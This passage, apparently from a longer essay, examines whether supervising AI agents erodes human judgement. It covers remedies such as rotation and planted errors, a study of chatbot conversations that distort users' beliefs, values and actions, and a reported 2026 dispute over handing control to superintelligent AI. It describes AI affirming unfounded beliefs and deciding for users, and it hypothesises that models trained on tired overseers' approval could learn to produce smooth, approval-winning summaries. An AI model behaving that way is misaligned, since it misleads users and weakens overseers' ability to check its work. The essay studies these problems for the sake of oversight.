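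Osmani thinks two people can build the same loop and get opposite results, because one uses it to speed up work they understand and the other uses it to avoid understanding the work. The experiment on learners fits this. But Osmani's explanation relies heavily on personal discipline, and a developer whose employer counts merged changes has a reason to keep merging code they don't understand.

### Whether overseeing agents wears down the overseer

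Mitchell and colleagues make a stronger claim than Bainbridge does: "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that agents produce more material than anyone can read, so overseers fall back on shortcuts. This gives them less practice at careful judgement, and as their judgement weakens, they rely on shortcuts more.

Mitchell and colleagues also raise the possibility that overseers' fatigue could affect the AI itself. Developers train and evaluate models partly on whether users approve of the results. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training can reward confident summaries and simplified plans that make the next overseer more likely to approve, even if no developer intends this. Nobody has yet shown this happening with agents.

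The evidence cited for the human half of the argument is uneven. Much of it concerns people who use AI to do a task, such as students writing essays, rather than people who supervise AI. One cited study recorded weaker connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a chatbot, but they might only have been working less hard at the time, so the result doesn't establish a lasting loss of ability. By contrast, reviewers in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues improved with practice, though they got prompt feedback, which overseers of real agents seldom get. It seems safer to say that oversight without feedback or practice doesn't maintain skill than to say that overseeing destroys it.

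Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a page for someone to judge, whereas an agent carries out a plan while its overseer tries to keep up. That difference is real, but people could also adapt by developing better habits about what to delegate, and Mitchell and colleagues don't rule this out.

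#### The proposed remedies and their evidence

Mitchell and colleagues list about two dozen remedies that developers and employers could adopt. Some have support from experiments on older kinds of automation, but hardly any have support from experiments on AI agents.

**Deliberate friction** makes overseers think before accepting an answer, for instance by having them record their own view first or choose when to see the AI's advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested such designs on 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. The designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. People liked the most effective designs least, and the benefit was greater for those who enjoy effortful thinking. But judging first didn't help the doctors who classified heart sounds with a failing AI. Friction probably works better when the person has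 the skill to judge well alone.

**Rotation** moves people between supervising a task and doing it. Raja Parasuraman and colleagues tested this in 1996 with people who monitored an automated engine display in a flight simulator while doing two other tasks. All of them missed many failures at first. Some then did the engine task by hand for ten minutes, and afterwards they caught significantly more failures than those who had only watched. It is encouraging that so little manual work helped, but the task was simple and the study doesn't show how long the benefit would last in a working week.

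**Practice without AI** resembles Bainbridge's advice that operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift or, if they can't, train on a simulator. The evidence from pilots suggests that a reviewer would gain more from an hour of tracing an unfamiliar fault than from an hour of typing code. No trial seems to have compared people who oversee agents with and without such sessions, so the case for them rests on analogy.

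**Planted errors** show whether an overseer is still paying attention. Airport security staff already see fake weapons in some of their X-ray images. Planting errors may also help overseers catch real ones, because people are bad at finding rare things. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching simulated luggage missed 7% of targets when half the bags contained one, and 30% when one bag in a hundred did. Bainbridge warned against making the automation itself fail more often, since operators would stop trusting it. Mitchell and colleagues worry that employers could use the results to judge staff for other purposes.

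All of these remedies take time away from the work that AI was meant to speed up. A team that works without agents one day in twenty loses up to 5% of its output, and it may notice the benefit only in an emergency.

### When people hand over their own judgement

People also consult AI about decisions outside work. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead people to hold false beliefs, adopt values that weren't their own, or act in ways that didn't reflect their own values.

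| What the conversation could distort | Example | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI confirms a user's unfounded theory | About 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The AI decides for the user whether a partner is behaving badly | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The AI writes a personal message that the user sends unchanged | About 1 in 6,000 |

These rates are low, but 100 million conversations a day would include roughly 77,000 severe cases of the first kind. Milder cases were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50 conversations. The problem was concentrated in conversations about personal subjects such as relationships.

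Users rated the potentially disempowering conversations more favourably than others. Ratings fell below average where there were signs that users had acted on the AI's judgement or sent messages it had written, and some of these users expressed regret. People who seemed to have acted on false beliefs kept rating the conversations highly, presumably because they still held those beliefs. A company that trained its models on ratings alone would therefore reward some of the most harmful conversations.

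The study used a model to judge the potential for harm from text, and the researchers couldn't track what happened to people afterwards. Someone who asks for a message and sends it unchanged may just have liked it. The data also come from one company's chatbot, so they don't measure how often people give up judgement to agents at work.

### Approving steps or setting goals

Many people who want a human in the loop think that people keep control by deciding each step. Their case is stronger than the record of permission prompts might suggest, because people often discover what they want while doing a task, as some users of the web-browsing agent did. Someone who only sets the goal loses those chances to change it. Some people also value the work for its own sake. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process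 back to manual.

Small hand-overs to AI can also add up to a large loss of human control, even if no AI seeks power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work and generates the tax revenue, institutions have less reason to serve people, just as governments funded by oil have less need to please their citizens. Each hand-over makes sense to whoever makes it, since a company that refuses may lose to one that accepts. The effects also reinforce one another, because companies that no longer need many workers can spend their profits on lobbying for rules that suit them.

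This argument about incentives relies on historical comparisons rather than measurements. It depends largely on whether formal rights would still protect people once governments no longer needed their labour. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them, which suggests that votes can protect people who aren't economically useful. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that votes count because governments have always needed the cooperation of the wider population. The argument also gives little support to permission prompts, because approving an agent's commands gives a worker no extra bargaining power if the employer could remove the approvals without losing anything.

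The opposing view is that people gain agency by choosing goals and leaving the steps to machines, and that clicking "approve" never gave them control. A homeowner who hires a builder still controls the house while someone else lays the bricks. Claude Code users reject far more plans than individual commands, which fits the idea that people use their judgement on choices that matter to them. One rule about translations also lets Osmani control what happens to dozens of proposals a day, which he could hardly do by reading each one.

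But setting goals gives people control only if they can foresee what the goals will lead to and can tell when the result is wrong. In Yan's experiment, people who set rules in advance felt in control but were less well protected than those who reviewed each action. Comprehension debt makes this problem worse over time, since a developer who no longer understands the shop's code can't set sensible limits for an agent that changes it. Leaving the steps to machines increases people's agency while they can still take the steps over again, but it becomes riskier as they lose that ability.

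### The user and the person affected

Both views are mostly about the user, who often isn't the person with the most at stake. Suppose a landlord asks an agent to find reliable tenants. The landlord gains agency because the agent can compare 200 applications that the landlord would never have read. An applicant whom the agent wrongly rejects because of an old address gains nothing. Having the landlord approve each rejection wouldn't help the applicant unless the landlord looked into the mistake.

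An applicant's control over a landlord's decision depends on being able to learn the reason for it, correct the wrong address and get the decision changed. The legal right to a human decision protects the applicant's control, while a permission prompt protects the control of the landlord, who is the AI's user. The two can conflict, because every right of appeal limits what the landlord can decide by pressing a button. AI can also help the weaker party, for instance if the applicant uses an agent to find the error and write the appeal.

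### The November 2026 dispute over superintelligent AI

In autumn 2026 AI leaders began to argue in public about handing decisions over to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than any person. In October Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told a Harvard audience that the industry had a "silent consensus" that machines would come to direct society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said people shared this view because they thought it was inevitable, and he urged listeners to reject it. He turned the lecture into an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), which he presented as his own opinion and not OpenAI's.

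Some people think handing control to an AI would be good. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's, provided people had first satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned with their aims. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that, what democracy would mean afterwards, and when most of humanity would have consented. If the AI turned out to be benevolent, only the first objection would disappear.

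The argument became a dispute between companies on 25 November. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) cited unnamed sources who said that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Their reasoning resembles the case for driverless cars, in that once an AI can prevent disasters better than any person, more people will die if humans keep making the decisions. Mills also listed remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

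Executives at Anthropic's rivals had been defending human control without naming the company. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people shouldn't accept a "handover" of society to AI, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished governing a society from completing a task. He said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that handing government to it would be "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). For tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software, he wrote that more autonomy would save many lives in some cases, but that society might need to slow some uses to limit job losses and to restrict how independently AI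 builds more powerful AI (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, notes that Altman had called a gradual handover "a terrible idea" earlier that month, the same words Amodei used. These executives all sell systems that automate more and more work, and Anthropic had listed its shares the week before, so each had commercial reasons to sound reassuring.

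Observers disagree about whether the reply was candid. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei didn't address his earlier remarks, and Axios stood by its report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the reply consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

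Most of the remarks that Mills collected fit Amodei's distinction, because a life-critical decision can still be a single task. The remark that fits worst comes from a 2024 essay, in which Amodei described a possible economy where AI systems distribute resources based on their judgements about what to reward in people. That would be close to governing, though he offered it as one possibility and said those judgements could derive from human values. The evidence for what his employees believe comes from people whom Mills didn't name.

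The distinction is clear for a taxi ride, since the passenger still chooses the destination and the state can withdraw the company's permit. It is less clear for a program that decides housing claims. Deciding one claim is a task, but deciding 100,000 of them amounts to setting a large part of a city's housing policy. A society could lose much of its control this way while still holding elections, which is the outcome Kulveit and colleagues fear.

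Mowshowitz doubts that anyone has a workable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligent AI. He thinks every alternative to handing over control is at least as bad, except not building such AI. He describes a proposal by Boaz Barak to have AI systems monitor other AI systems under human control. The proposal would need a limit on the pace of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set.

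Apollo Research more modestly asks that governments get reports on how much AI companies have automated their own development work. Those reports would be more useful if they also covered whether staff could still do the work themselves. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic said that Claude wrote over 90% of its codebase in September, but that figure doesn't measure how many of its engineers could take over if they had to.
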